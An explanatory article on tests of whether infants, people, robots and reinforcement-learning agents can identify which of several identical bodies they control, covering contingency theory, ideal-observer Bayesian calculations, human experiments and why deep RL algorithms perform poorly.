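# Tests of whether an agent can identify the body it controls

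## The question of which body an agent controls

Self-orienting means working out which entity in an environment one is, in order to act there. Psychologists, roboticists and AI researchers test for it by showing a person, an animal or a machine several moving bodies, only one of which the subject controls. A small computer game can serve as such a test. The game has four identical squares on a grid, and the player has four unlabelled keys. The player succeeds only when their own square reaches the goal cell, but isn't told which square that is or what each key does. Each key press moves the player's square one cell in the direction assigned to that key, and moves each of the other three one cell in a random direction.

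Suppose the first press sends one square up, one left and two right. The player can't yet tell which square is hers, because she doesn't know which direction the key moves it. If she presses the same key again, her square will repeat its movement, so she can rule out any square that moves in a different direction. A randomly moving square has a one-in-four chance of repeating its movement, so a wrong candidate may last a press or two but seldom much longer. Once one square is left, she can watch it while she tries the other keys, then steer it to the goal. People seem to play in this order. *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models*, a study with a grid world of this kind, describes human players as identifying their own square first and then navigating.

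Much of the vocabulary for such tests comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent is a system that chooses actions (here, key presses) and receives observations (here, the picture of the grid). People, including infants, and robots also count as agents. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on what it has observed. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward, a number that the designer attaches to outcomes such as reaching the goal. An avatar is a body in the test environment that an agent might control. The game above has four avatars, three of which are decoys, meaning that the tested agent does not control them. The control mapping is the rule that determines which movement each action produces. The player can identify the right square by contingency, the statistical dependence of an observed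 movement on the agent's own actions. A decoy may happen to go up when the player hoped to go up, but it would have done so whichever key she had pressed.

### A self as something an agent locates

De Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, start from a computational definition of the self that has two parts. The agent represents its body in a specific time and place, and it recognises the thing so represented as the agent, that is, as itself. The game pulls the two parts apart. A player can see all four squares and track them perfectly, and so represent her own body's position, before she has any idea which one is hers. Only the recognition is missing, and self-orienting supplies it. (Their human players did this almost optimally, and well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms did not.)

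Paul, Ullman, De Freitas and colleagues (2023) generalise the idea. They define having a self as the ability to "center", which means taking up a position in an environment while representing oneself as an agent there, and to "re-center", which means shifting that position when an unexpected problem requires it. This stipulated definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "self". The psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five selves, including an interpersonal, a private and a conceptual self (*Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, 2020). Tests with squares and keys concern the lowest of the five, the ecological self, which relates to a body and its surroundings.

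### Watson's contingency proposal

The idea that movement can reveal which body is one's own predates the games. John Watson, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, proposed that infants detect themselves by how closely what they sense depends on what they do. When a baby kicks, the brain sends a command to the leg, the baby feels the muscles and joints move, and the baby may see a foot go up. For the baby's own leg, the command, the feeling and the sight agree in timing, direction and force every time. A mobile set swinging by the kick matches less closely because it has its own rhythm, as does a mother's answering smile, because its timing and form depend on her.

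Watson's rule follows from this gradient. Perfect contingency implies that the stimulation comes from the baby's own body, and imperfect contingency implies a source outside it. In a passage that Stoytchev (2011) quotes in *Self-detection in robots*, Watson called stimulation with no contingency ambiguous, presumably because somebody else may be moving the baby's foot. He also quantified the degree of contingency, with one index for sufficiency and one for necessity.

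Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, tested whether infants have the ability that this rule requires. They sat twenty infants aged five months in front of two screens for four minutes. One screen showed the infant's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another infant's legs. The infants spent 65% of their looking time on the recording. To prevent infants from comparing the screens with the sight of their own legs, the experimenters gave a second group of twenty a large bib that hid everything below the waist. These infants spent 66% of their looking time on the recording. The infants might also have recognised their own clothes or the shape of their legs, so the experimenters showed a third group a recording of the same infant, made minutes earlier in the same outfit. The two pictures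 then differed almost only in whether the legs moved in time with the infant's own, and the infants spent 69% of their looking time on the recording. Three-month-olds, tested with the bib and another infant's legs, showed no overall preference, though most looked predominantly at one screen or the other.

The samples are small, but the three results with five-month-olds agree closely, and the third is hard to explain unless the infants somehow compared felt and seen movement. Longer looking at one screen shows that an infant can tell the two apart, but not that the infant takes either picture to be itself. Bahrick and Watson conceded that they could not tell from their data whether the infants perceived themselves or only a match. A game with a goal requires more of the player, because she has to act on her answer. If she has picked the wrong square, she will be trying to steer something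 that does not respond.

In these games, the word "body" also has a broader meaning than usual. It refers to whatever the agent's actions control. A square that follows every key press meets Watson's criterion for being part of oneself, even though no player thinks of it as part of their physical body.

### How this differs from the mirror mark test

The best-known test of self-recognition in animals, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced with chimpanzees in 1970, measures a different ability. An experimenter secretly marks a part of the animal's body that it cannot see directly, then provides a mirror. The animal passes if it touches or scrapes the mark only when it can see its reflection. To pass, it must connect the reflection with its own body and notice that its appearance has changed. Watson (1994), in *Detection of self*, separated the two abilities using two terms from the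 psychologists Michael Lewis and Jeanne Brooks-Gunn. The "categorical self" involves some memory of one's unique features, and Watson cited Gallup's work for it. The "existential self" requires only that one can tell self from nonself at least momentarily, which was the ability he wanted to explain. A test with four identical squares measures only the existential self, because knowing what one looks like doesn't help when all the squares look the same.

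We can therefore infer little about self-orienting from results on the mark test. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* reports that all ten fish in one experiment scraped their throats after seeing a parasite-like mark there in a mirror, and none did so before. Gorillas have mostly failed the test. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* reports that this may be because gorillas avoid looking one another in the face and so do not look straight at their reflection either. Even among great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30–40% of individuals pass. An animal that never inspects its reflection, or does not care about a smudge, may still be able to tell which moving thing it controls.

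Recognizing oneself in a mirror probably involves both self-detection and self-recognition. People know their own face from a remembered image of it, according to *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, but an animal that has never seen its face must first discover that the reflection is its own, and the way the reflection moves is an obvious clue. Stoytchev finds it plausible that self-recognition passes through such a stage of self-detection. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that can see, tests the two abilities in separate conditions. In one, the agent must use a mirror to find out the hidden colour of its own body. In another, it must determine which reflection its own actions cause.

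### Three meanings of "self-model"

Broadly, a self-model is information inside an agent that represents its own body or causal influence and helps guide its behaviour. People use the term for very different systems, so it matters which kind of self-model a test result supports.

At one extreme, an agent controls its body skillfully with no readable representation of it. *Body schema or the body as its own best model* (Hoffmann, 2022) gives the octopus as an example. Researchers have found no map of the body in its central nervous system, and its arms can bend in a virtually unlimited number of ways, which would make each posture very hard to calculate. On one hypothesis, the octopus bends an arm, aims the base at the target, lets a wave of muscle activation carry the bend outward, and stops when the suckers touch something, so it need not know how long the arm is. Trained software can also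 lack a readable representation of its body. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as modeling the self and the task together in one statistical model. Such a policy might steer the right square to the goal even though no identifiable part of the policy represents which square it controls. Whether it counts as having a self-model then depends partly on how thoroughly one searches for it.

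A self/other classifier is easier to recognise. Stoytchev put six coloured markers on a robot arm and let the robot see only where the markers were and whether they were moving. The arm first made random movements, from which the robot learnt the usual delay between a motor command and the visible movement. It then labelled a marker "self" if its movements regularly followed commands after that delay, and "other" if they came too soon or too late. These labels can be read directly and remain when the arm is still, but they contain nothing about the arm's shape, reach or weight. The game with four squares requires about as much, since the agent only has to keep one label on the right square until the trial ends.

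The most demanding meaning is a lasting representation that serves many tasks. This is close to what neuroscientists call the body schema, implicit knowledge of the body's form, how its parts can be arranged, and what follows for touch, vision and movement. Kwiatkowski and colleagues made simulated robots move at random and trained a network on the results to predict a robot's next state from its present state and action. They then trained policies using only those predictions. A robot that had learnt to walk this way could then learn to jump without any new experience of its body. The benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning grew with the number of ways the body could move (R² = 0.90), though that correlation rests on only six robots. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) presents another model meant for reuse, a network that takes a set of joint angles and represents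 the space the robot's body would then occupy.

A representation of this sort may also arise without being planned. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop in a repeating cycle, and looked for groups of artificial neurons that were active together. One large group changed much less than the rest from task to task. When they froze this group during further learning, the robot did better than when they froze an equally large group of the other neurons; when they damaged it, the robot did worse. They call this group a minimal self because, they argue, the agent is the only thing common to every task. But the floor and gravity also stayed the same, so some of what the stable neurons encode may be about the world.

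Success in the four-squares game would not show that an agent has a representation of this kind. The player's square may change from trial to trial, so the agent carries over only the skill of finding it.

### Why researchers measure it

Contingency interests researchers who study infants and animals because a sense of one's own body may begin with it. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) describes detecting one's own effects as "presumably a core mechanism" by which an infant first tells its body from its surroundings and then learns to control that body. Infants and animals cannot answer questions about this, so experimenters need tasks that let them infer the answer from behaviour.

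Roboticists have a practical reason to study this question, because a robot that can find out what it controls could change its gripper, or most of its body, and still keep track of which parts are its own. Stoytchev gives the example of a robot made of many identical modules. If one module breaks, the robot could check whether that module is still attached by observing whether it moves when a neighbouring module's motors move, and then start a repair.

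The third use is to check AI systems. Developers may intend a system to work without any model of itself, but leaving a self-modelling component out of the design does not guarantee this, since the robots of Jhunjhunwala and colleagues had no such component either. Evaluators already look for more elaborate forms of self-knowledge. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests for language-model agents, measures whether an agent can understand and exploit the fact that it is part of the environment it acts in. Finding one's own avatar is a much smaller achievement, but it is easier to score, and the experimenter knows the right answer.

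### Four ways to make the trial harder

When decoys move randomly, an agent can usually identify the square it controls by holding down one key and picking the square with the steadiest course, without comparing any movement with its own actions. Four changes to the trial make such shortcuts less reliable or test what the agent does when its earlier conclusions stop being true.

- A replay decoy repeats recorded movements, often the agent's own from an earlier trial, so it moves in a familiar style but does not respond to present actions.
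- A same-policy copy is a decoy under the control of a second running instance of the agent's policy, so it pursues the same goal in the same manner, and only its dependence on somebody else's choices gives it away.
- An action-to-effect delay puts time between an action and the first visible movement it causes, so the agent has to compare what it sees now with what it did some steps ago.
- Remapping changes the control mapping, usually without announcement, so an agent that has already found its avatar sees it stop obeying in the accustomed way and has to work out whether the controls have changed or it had the wrong body all along.

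## How an ideal observer finds its own body

To judge how well an agent self-orients, we need to know how well it could have done. An ideal observer provides that standard by calculating every conclusion the evidence supports. For the game with four squares, this calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### One hypothesis for each avatar

Begin with an easier version of the game, in which the player knows what every key does. There are four hypotheses, one for each avatar that might be hers. She has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a probability of 1/4, its prior. After a key press, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that avatar *i* is hers:

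P(*i* | movements, key) = P(*i*) × P(movements | *i*, key) ÷ S

The second factor is the probability of everything the four avatars just did if avatar *i* is the player's. S is the sum of this product over all four avatars, and dividing by it (normalising) makes the four new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose she presses "up", and the four avatars move up, left, up and down. If the first avatar is hers, it was certain to move up, and each of the three decoys had a 1/4 chance of moving as it did, so the probability of these movements is 1 × (1/4)³ = 1/64. The same is true if the third is hers. The second and fourth did not move up, so the probability is zero if either is hers. Multiplying by the prior of 1/4 for each avatar gives 1/256, 0, 1/256 and 0, which normalise to 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0. The decoys' factor of 1/64 cancels because it is the same under every hypothesis. With random decoys,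 the player therefore only needs to check whether each avatar's movements match her key presses.

A decoy matches one key press with probability 1/4 and *n* presses in a row with probability 4⁻ⁿ. The chance that all three decoys have failed to match at least one of *n* presses, leaving only the true body, is (1 − 4⁻ⁿ)³. This is about 0.42 after one press, 0.82 after two and 0.95 after three. The player needs 1.8 presses on average to be certain.

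Adding decoys makes the problem only slightly harder. Each press removes about three quarters of the decoys, so having four times as many requires about one more press. People also seem to handle extra decoys well. In an experiment reported in *Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing*, participants searched a display of moving items for a target. When they controlled the target themselves, their accuracy did not fall as the number of distractors rose.

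### When the keys are unknown

In the full game, the player doesn't know which key does what. If each of the four keys moves the body in a different direction, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible control mappings. Each mapping could apply to any of the four bodies, which makes 96 hypotheses. The update rule is the same as before.

The first press now gives no evidence about identity. Whichever way an avatar moves, 6 of the 24 mappings assign that direction to the key. So 6 of each avatar's 24 hypotheses remain, and its total probability is still 1/4. The press reduces the 96 hypotheses to 24, but everything the player learns from it has the form "if this square is mine, then this key moves it left".

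The second key press can help the observer tell its avatar from the decoys, and repeating the first key works better than pressing a different one. If the observer repeats the key, its avatar must move in the same direction as before, which a random decoy does with probability 1/4. If it presses a different key, its avatar must move in a different direction, which a random decoy does with probability 3/4. After two presses, the probability that the observer has found the right square is 0.42 with the same key and less than 0.02 with two different keys.

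| Presses | Known keys | Unknown keys, same key each time | Unknown keys, a new key each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

*Probability that only the true body is still consistent with what the player has seen.*

The player can work out the mapping and find her body together, even though she seems to need each to find the other. The lock in *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) poses a very similar puzzle. Its screen shows the ten digits, some in yellow and some in grey. The user thinks of the next digit of the code and presses a button to report its colour, but the buttons are unmarked and only the user knows which one means yellow and which means grey. For each possible digit, the software works out what every press would have meant if the user had that digit in mind. If the digit is wrong,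 the same button will soon have meant yellow on one press and grey on another. The software picks the digit that gives the buttons the most consistent meanings, which also reveals what each button means. Repeating a key in the grid game exposes decoys in the same way, because if a decoy were the player's body, that key would soon have two meanings.

### When the body does not always obey

Real bodies don't always move as commanded, and some games add noise on purpose. Suppose the player knows which key commands which direction, and the avatar obeys 80% of the time and otherwise moves in one of the four directions at random, possibly the commanded one. The avatar then moves in the commanded direction with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.85, and in each of the other three with probability 0.05. A decoy moves in each direction with probability 0.25.

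One disobedient step no longer rules an avatar out. If an avatar moves as commanded, the odds that it is under control rather than moving at random rise by a factor of 0.85/0.25 = 3.4. If it doesn't, they fall to a fifth. We can measure this evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. For the player's own avatar, the average per action is

0.85 × log₂ 3.4 + 0.15 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1.15 bits,

compared with 2 bits under perfect control. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how quickly evidence builds up for a true hypothesis over a false one.

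The decoys' movements also count, because each failure to obey is evidence against that decoy. To compare two avatars, the player only needs to count how many times each has obeyed. Each additional obedient step one avatar has over the other multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.85/0.05 = 17. A lead of one step over all three rivals gives an avatar a probability of 85%, and a lead of two gives 99%. The true body gains an average of 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6 of a step per action on any one decoy, so a lead of two takes between three and four actions on average, and somewhat longer against three decoys at once.

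Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, ran a calculation of this kind on Nico, the head, arm and torso of a humanoid robot with the proportions of a one-year-old. For every moving object in view, Nico compared three hypotheses: it was Nico itself, another agent, or inanimate. The priors were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. At each moment, Nico multiplied the current probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what it had just seen under that hypothesis, then normalised. It used only whether the object was moving and whether its own motors were running, not the direction of movement. From four minutes of watching its arm, Nico had learnt that its body appeared to move 73% of the time when the motors ran and 11% of the time when they didn't. Inanimate objects appeared to move about 2% of the time. Motion seen while the motors were running therefore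 raised the odds of "self" over "inanimate" by a factor of about 36. In front of a mirror, Nico classed its reflection as "self" after a single complete arm movement in all twenty repetitions of the experiment.

Unlike Nico, the player knows that exactly one square is hers, so evidence for one square is evidence against the others. Nico classified each object separately, so it could label both its arm and the arm's reflection as "self". This makes sense in front of a mirror, but in the grid game it would ignore the fact that only one square is the player's.

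### Choosing what to press

So far the ideal observer has only interpreted results, but a player also chooses her actions, and some reveal more than others. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) analyses the general problem, in which a decision maker picks each test based on earlier results. It measures uncertainty by entropy, the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over the hypotheses. Four equally likely bodies have an entropy of 2 bits. An action's expected information is the average amount by which its result will lower the entropy.

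With known keys and perfect control, pressing any key first gives an expected 1.32 bits of information. Naghshvar and Javidi explain that the average number of tests can't be lower than the starting uncertainty divided by the most uncertainty one test can remove. Here the minimum is 2/1.32, or about 1.5 presses. The true average is higher, at 1.8, because later presses remove less uncertainty when fewer candidates are left.

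When the player doesn't know what the keys do, the best second press depends on what she wants to learn. Repeating the first key yields 1.32 bits about identity and nothing about the other keys. A new key yields only 0.35 bits about identity but another 1.58 bits about the mapping, for a total of 1.93. An agent that maximised information about all 96 hypotheses would therefore try a new key, and be slower to find its body. It would lose nothing in the long run, because after any four presses that include at least three different keys, a given decoy has survived with probability 3/32, whatever the order. A player who will need three keys anyway can therefore repeat the first one without needing extra presses, and she then has fewer squares to watch while she tries the others. This may partly explain why people find their square before they navigate, as *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language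 and Reasoning Models* describes.

An unusual sequence of movements can be a better test than repetition when the agent knows how its movements should appear, because another person is unlikely to produce the same sequence by chance. In *Control over self and others' face* (Wen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), twenty people moved their own faces to control a face on a screen, which was either their own or the experimenter's. They knew that raising an eyebrow should raise the eyebrow on the screen. Participants made larger and more varied movements with the experimenter's face, which Wen and colleagues interpret as exploration by people who do not yet believe that they are in control. The effect on variety was modest (p = 0.029), and people may have other reasons to keep still when looking at themselves.

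The player also has to reach a goal. If she knows what each key does and the decoys move at random, every press is an equally good test, so she loses no information by steering her most likely candidate towards the goal. If she doesn't know what the keys do, finding her body and reaching the goal can conflict. When the first press moved most of the candidates away from the goal, repeating it is the best test of which one she controls, but it will probably add two steps, one away from the goal and one back.

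To weigh information against cost, the player should maximise total expected information divided by total expected cost. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) shows that a more obvious rule, which divides each action's information by its cost and averages these scores, can perform badly. Suppose two rivals to the true hypothesis remain. One test gives evidence only against the first, and an equally informative test at nine times the cost gives evidence only against the second. The player must rule out both rivals, so she should use the two tests equally often. But the costlier test scores only a ninth as much per use, so a rule that tries to balance the scores against the two rivals will choose it nine times out of ten. In simulations, the correct rule cut the average cost by up to 90% compared with averaging the scores.

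To decide when to stop testing, Naghshvar and Javidi minimise the expected number of tests plus a penalty for a wrong answer multiplied by the chance of giving one. Once that expected penalty is no more than one test, further testing can't reduce the total. Take a player who is 85% sure of her square. If steering the wrong one would waste five steps, her expected loss is 0.75 of a step and she should set off. If it would waste twenty, the expected loss is three steps, and another test may be worthwhile. In a follow-up, *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025), Vershinin and colleagues prove that, when each action has a fixed cost, the lowest achievable expected cost grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable error rate, so high certainty adds fairly little to the cost. Mistakes matter even less in the grid game, because every step towards the goal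 is also a test, and a player who has picked the wrong square will soon see it stop following her moves.

Living things also appear to weigh information against time, errors and effort. Ahmad, Huang and Yu (2014), in *Cost-sensitive Bayesian control policy in human active sensing*, modelled where people look when they search for a target. A model that minimised time, errors and eye movements together matched people's searches better than earlier models, including one that only maximised information. *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* goes further and argues that animals' sensing movements arise from controlling the task itself, with no separate aim of gathering information. On either account, a player who passes up the most informative key may still be playing well.

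### The benchmark

The benchmark for later results is how many more actions an agent takes than the ideal observer. The ideal observer must play the same game with the same prior knowledge, and choose its actions to minimize the average number it needs. Under perfect control, it needs an average of 1.8 presses to find the right square with certainty if it knows the keys, and 2.8 if it doesn't, because the first press then gives it no information. An agent that takes an average of six presses to settle on its square without knowing the keys takes 3.2 more than the ideal observer.

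Many agents never report which square they think is theirs, so an experimenter can only count the actions they take to reach the goal. The ideal observer's count must therefore include both finding itself and travelling to the goal. The shortest path would be too strict a standard, because even a perfect reasoner needs some actions to find out where it is. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* describes human players as nearly optimal, a claim that depends on this kind of comparison.

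An excess may arise because the agent chooses uninformative actions, or because it chooses good ones but fails to draw the right conclusion from the results. Yang, Lengyel and Wolpert (2016), in *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, separated these causes in people who categorised a pattern by looking at one place at a time. They combined an ideal observer, which interprets what the eye has seen, with an algorithm that picks the best place to look next. Participants did markedly better when the algorithm chose for them. After allowing for prior biases, perceptual noise and inaccurate eye movements, Yang and colleagues estimated that people's own choices were around 70% efficient. The same method works in the grid game. An experimenter can give the ideal observer the agent's key presses and the movements that followed, and note when it becomes certain. Any further presses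 the agent makes before settling on a square reflect slow inference. If the ideal observer itself takes a long time to become certain, that suggests the agent chose poorly or decoys happened to match.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The harder versions of the test break the assumptions behind these numbers. One assumption is that a decoy's move matches the player's command one time in four, whatever she does. A replay decoy matches whenever she repeats her recorded choice, so if she always opens with the same three presses, it may match all three. A same-policy copy breaks the related assumption that decoys move without regard to the goal. The goal often favors the same direction for the copy and the agent, so the probability of the copy's movement is no longer a constant that drops out of the calculation.

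When feedback is delayed, a movement no longer corresponds to the action just before it. An observer that still pairs the two will compare its avatar's movements with the wrong commands, and its own body may then seem to follow its commands no better than a decoy does. Even Nico's confidence sometimes dipped, probably because its motors took a moment to reach a visible speed. If the delay is known, the observer can shift the comparison by that amount. Gold and Scassellati's *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* describes a robot that uses this kind of timing to recognise its own motion.

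Remapping the controls breaks the assumption that the true hypothesis stays true. With perfect control, an observer that has found its body and learnt the mapping gives every other hypothesis a probability of exactly zero. If the controls then change, the avatar soon makes a movement that the remaining hypothesis rules out. All 96 probabilities are then zero, and normalising them would mean dividing by zero. The observer can recover only if it has assumed from the start that there is a small chance of the controls changing at every step.

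## People and deep reinforcement learning in games with several candidate bodies

For a 2022 working paper, *What Would It Mean for a Machine to Have a Self?*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues built several "self-finding" tasks and tested both people and machines on them. The tasks are simple video games in which a player has to identify which of several candidate bodies she controls. In the version published in 2023, *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, 124 people played nearly optimally, while well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, whose policy is a many-layered neural network, were far from optimal.

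This is surprising because the same algorithms excel at much more complex video games, but arcade games rarely require players to work out which object they control. In Breakout, for example, the player always controls the paddle at the bottom of the screen, with the same controls for left and right. Training can therefore encode which object the player controls in the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a picture. If a game gives the player a different body on each level, knowing the body from one level doesn't help on the next, and the network has to learn a procedure for finding the new one.

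De Freitas and colleagues suggest that self-orienting allows people to cope flexibly with new settings. In the working paper, they describe it as a problem that any agent must solve continually, and as "a crucial target for engineers wishing to develop flexible agents". Whether that advice is sound depends on why the algorithms did badly. An algorithm might have no way to represent itself, or it might just lack a record of what happened two moves earlier.

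### When a player controls her body only partly

People can play near-optimally and still sometimes misidentify which body is theirs, because even an ideal observer will often be wrong when the evidence is poor. Kumar and Srinivasan (2014), in *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*, weakened the evidence on purpose and asked people which body they thought they had controlled.

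Sixteen volunteers used a joystick to steer a "wolf", a yellow circle. They tried to catch a "sheep", a blue circle that ran away, before any of seven other wolves did. The wolves looked identical apart from a number. Three of the others also chased the sheep, and four moved at random. The direction of the participant's wolf was a weighted average of the joystick's direction and the direction the chasing program would have set. The joystick's weight was 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, depending on the trial. When a wolf caught the sheep, the trial ended and the participant named the wolf she thought was hers. She then rated from 0 to 8 how much she identified with it and how much her actions had affected its movement.

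At a weight of ¼, holding the joystick at right angles to the autopilot's course turns the wolf by only 22.5 degrees. If the participant just chases the sheep, she hardly turns the wolf, because the autopilot is also steering toward the sheep. Her wolf then moves like the three computer-controlled chasers, which also head for the sheep. She could identify her wolf more easily by steering where a chaser wouldn't go, but she would lose time in the race.

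This may be why extra control did not help people win. Participants caught the sheep in 22% of trials, and the proportion did not differ significantly between levels of control. If all four chasers were equally good and the random wolves never won, each chaser would win 25% of the time. Winning is therefore a poor measure of self-orienting in this game. Below full control, the autopilot can help a participant catch the sheep even if she does not know which wolf is hers.

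When another wolf caught the sheep, participants who had correctly picked out their own wolf gave higher identification ratings the more control they had had. When their own wolf caught it, the amount of control made no significant difference. Kumar and Srinivasan conclude that control is hierarchical, with catching the sheep at a higher level than steering the wolf, and that people's sense of being a particular wolf depends on the highest level at which they succeed. They compare this to driving, where an experienced driver's sense of self is tied to reaching the destination and a beginner's to working the clutch and the brake.

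Their score is hard to interpret, however, because it combines how often people named a wolf with how strongly they identified with it. It is the sum of the ratings divided by the highest possible total for all the trials with that outcome. For example, a participant who wins four trials scores 20 out of 32 if she names her own wolf in all four and gives a rating of 5 each time. She gets the same score if she names it in only three, with ratings of 8, 8 and 4. A rise in the score could therefore mean that people were right more often, that they identified more strongly with the wolf, or both.

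In a second experiment, which examined mistakes, twenty-two volunteers played with four wolves: their own, one computer-controlled chaser and two that moved at random. The joystick provided a third, two thirds or all of the control over their own wolf. The earlier pattern appeared again, in ratings of influence as well as identification. When the chaser had caught the sheep, participants who named the wrong wolf gave significantly higher influence ratings if they had chosen the chaser than if they had chosen a random wolf. When their own wolf had caught the sheep, the ratings were about the same for both mistakes.

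Kumar and Srinivasan take this as evidence that people identify with whichever body seems to give them the most control. But some of the effect could be sensible guessing. A participant in the first experiment who has no idea which of the eight wolves is hers will be right 12.5% of the time if she names one at random, and 22% of the time if she always names the wolf that caught the sheep, because her own wolf made 22% of the catches. The catch is therefore good evidence for her, but much weaker evidence for someone who has already worked out which four wolves are chasers, since naming one of those at random would be right 25% of the time.

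Asking people before the sheep is caught would help to separate a feeling they had during play from a guess based on the result. An earlier experiment, described by Kumar and Srinivasan, gives some reason to think the feeling is real. People steered a virtual boat through disturbances and reported more control when the disturbances happened to carry the boat towards the goal.

These mistakes are compatible with the near-optimal play that De Freitas and colleagues found, because someone can make good use of weak evidence and still get the wrong answer. To say whether people played the wolf game well, we would need to know how often an ideal observer would name the right wolf after seeing the same joystick movements and chase.

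### The theory behind the games

Four of the people who made the self-finding games also wrote a theoretical companion to them, *Reverse-Engineering the Self* (Paul, Ullman and colleagues, 2022). They argue that to think for itself when it meets an unexpected problem, an agent must identify the environments it could be in, locate itself in the right one, and then frame the problem from that position. The games are small examples of this, since a player who has not found her square can see the goal but doesn't yet know whether it is to her left or her right.

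The mathematical starting point is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model of an agent whose observations don't reveal everything that matters about its situation. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and updates it after each action. Zhou (2023), in *Reverse-engineering the Self*, a set of slides about the theory, gives the update rule. In standard notation it is

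b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here b(s) is the agent's current probability for state s, and T is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. The sum runs over all the states the agent might have been in. O is the probability of observing z if the new state is s′, and ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

In the game with four squares, the hidden facts are which square the player controls and what each key does. The rule then amounts to the ideal observer's calculation, where T accounts for any chance that either fact changes during a level.

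Paul and colleagues add structure to this model by dividing the state into "which objects are where" and "where am I". The agent also has both a first-person and a third-person representation of itself. A player uses the third-person representation when she looks at a grid from above and thinks of one square as herself. Similarly, someone new to maps has to understand that the dot marking their position represents them as seen from overhead.

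On this account, Zhou lists four abilities that make up having a self. First, the agent constructs a "core self". Second, it builds a model of the environment that includes this core self. Third, it aligns the core self with its first-person and third-person representations, so that it is centred on its body as an agent. Fourth, it can move this centre when it needs to see a problem differently. A game with identical squares mainly tests a very simple case of the third ability.

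The fourth ability is re-centering, which the theory describes as replacing one model with another rather than slightly refining it. An agent does this when its current model no longer matches the world in some substantial way. Zhou's example is a person who wakes in a dark, unfamiliar room and feels around for the light switch. Once the light is on, she looks at the clock and realises she is late for a meeting where she is due to speak. She has to drop one problem and take up another, with different goals and different useful actions.

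An agent needs to re-center in this sense after a change of controls only if its model did not allow for such a change. The same change could therefore make one player rethink the whole game while being only a routine surprise to another.

Paul and colleagues propose that building this ability into machines could be an important step towards an artificial agent that thinks for itself. The poor results of deep reinforcement learning seem to support them, since a standard algorithm has no separate component for "where am I", but optimal play doesn't require one. An ordinary POMDP can include the identity of the player's square as one more hidden fact about the world, and its update rule will then give the same probabilities as a model that stores the identity separately. A separate component might still make the solution easier to learn or to carry over to a new game, but it could also make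 the calculations harder.

### Memory

There are more ordinary explanations for poor play. Moreno, Humplik and colleagues (2018) state in *Neural belief states for partially observed domains* that when observations are partial or noisy, a policy that uses only the current one is generally suboptimal. The best policy must in principle depend on the whole history of observations and actions, or on a summary of it that is sufficient to predict what the agent will observe next. In the four-squares game, the positions of the squares and the player's probabilities for each body and control mapping would be such a summary.

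A single picture of four identical squares normally does not show which one the keys control. An algorithm that sees only the current picture can therefore learn the rules of the game perfectly and still be unable to tell which square is its own. Even if it identified its square on the last move, it has no memory in which to store that result.

A short memory is of limited help. The original deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games, received the last four screens as its input, enough to show three movements. If an algorithm with this input plays the four-squares game without knowing what the keys do, and presses the same key three times, there is an 82% chance that its own square is the only candidate left. Up to this point, it does as well as an ideal observer that pressed the same keys.

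The algorithm has more difficulty identifying its square when it changes direction. After one press of a different key, the last four screens show its square moving twice in one direction and then once in another. A decoy moves this way with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Even if the algorithm has a record of when it changed keys, the chance that only its own square fits falls to (13/16)³, or about 54%. The four screens no longer include the earlier one that could have ruled out the other candidates. An agent with a lasting memory avoids this problem because it can ignore a square for the rest of the level after ruling it out.

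An experimenter can test this explanation by giving the same algorithm a recurrent network, which passes information from each step to the next, and giving it its previous actions as well as the screens. If its play then becomes nearly optimal, the original algorithm failed because it lacked memory. The new network would have learnt to keep track of one hidden fact, but this would not show that it has the elaborate self that Paul and colleagues describe.

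### What the levels teach

Memory is useful only if training rewards its use. If the player's body always starts in the top left corner, the network can learn to steer that square and ignore the rest, and it will appear to have mastered self-orienting. When the experimenter then assigns one of the four bodies at random, the network will pick the right one only a quarter of the time.

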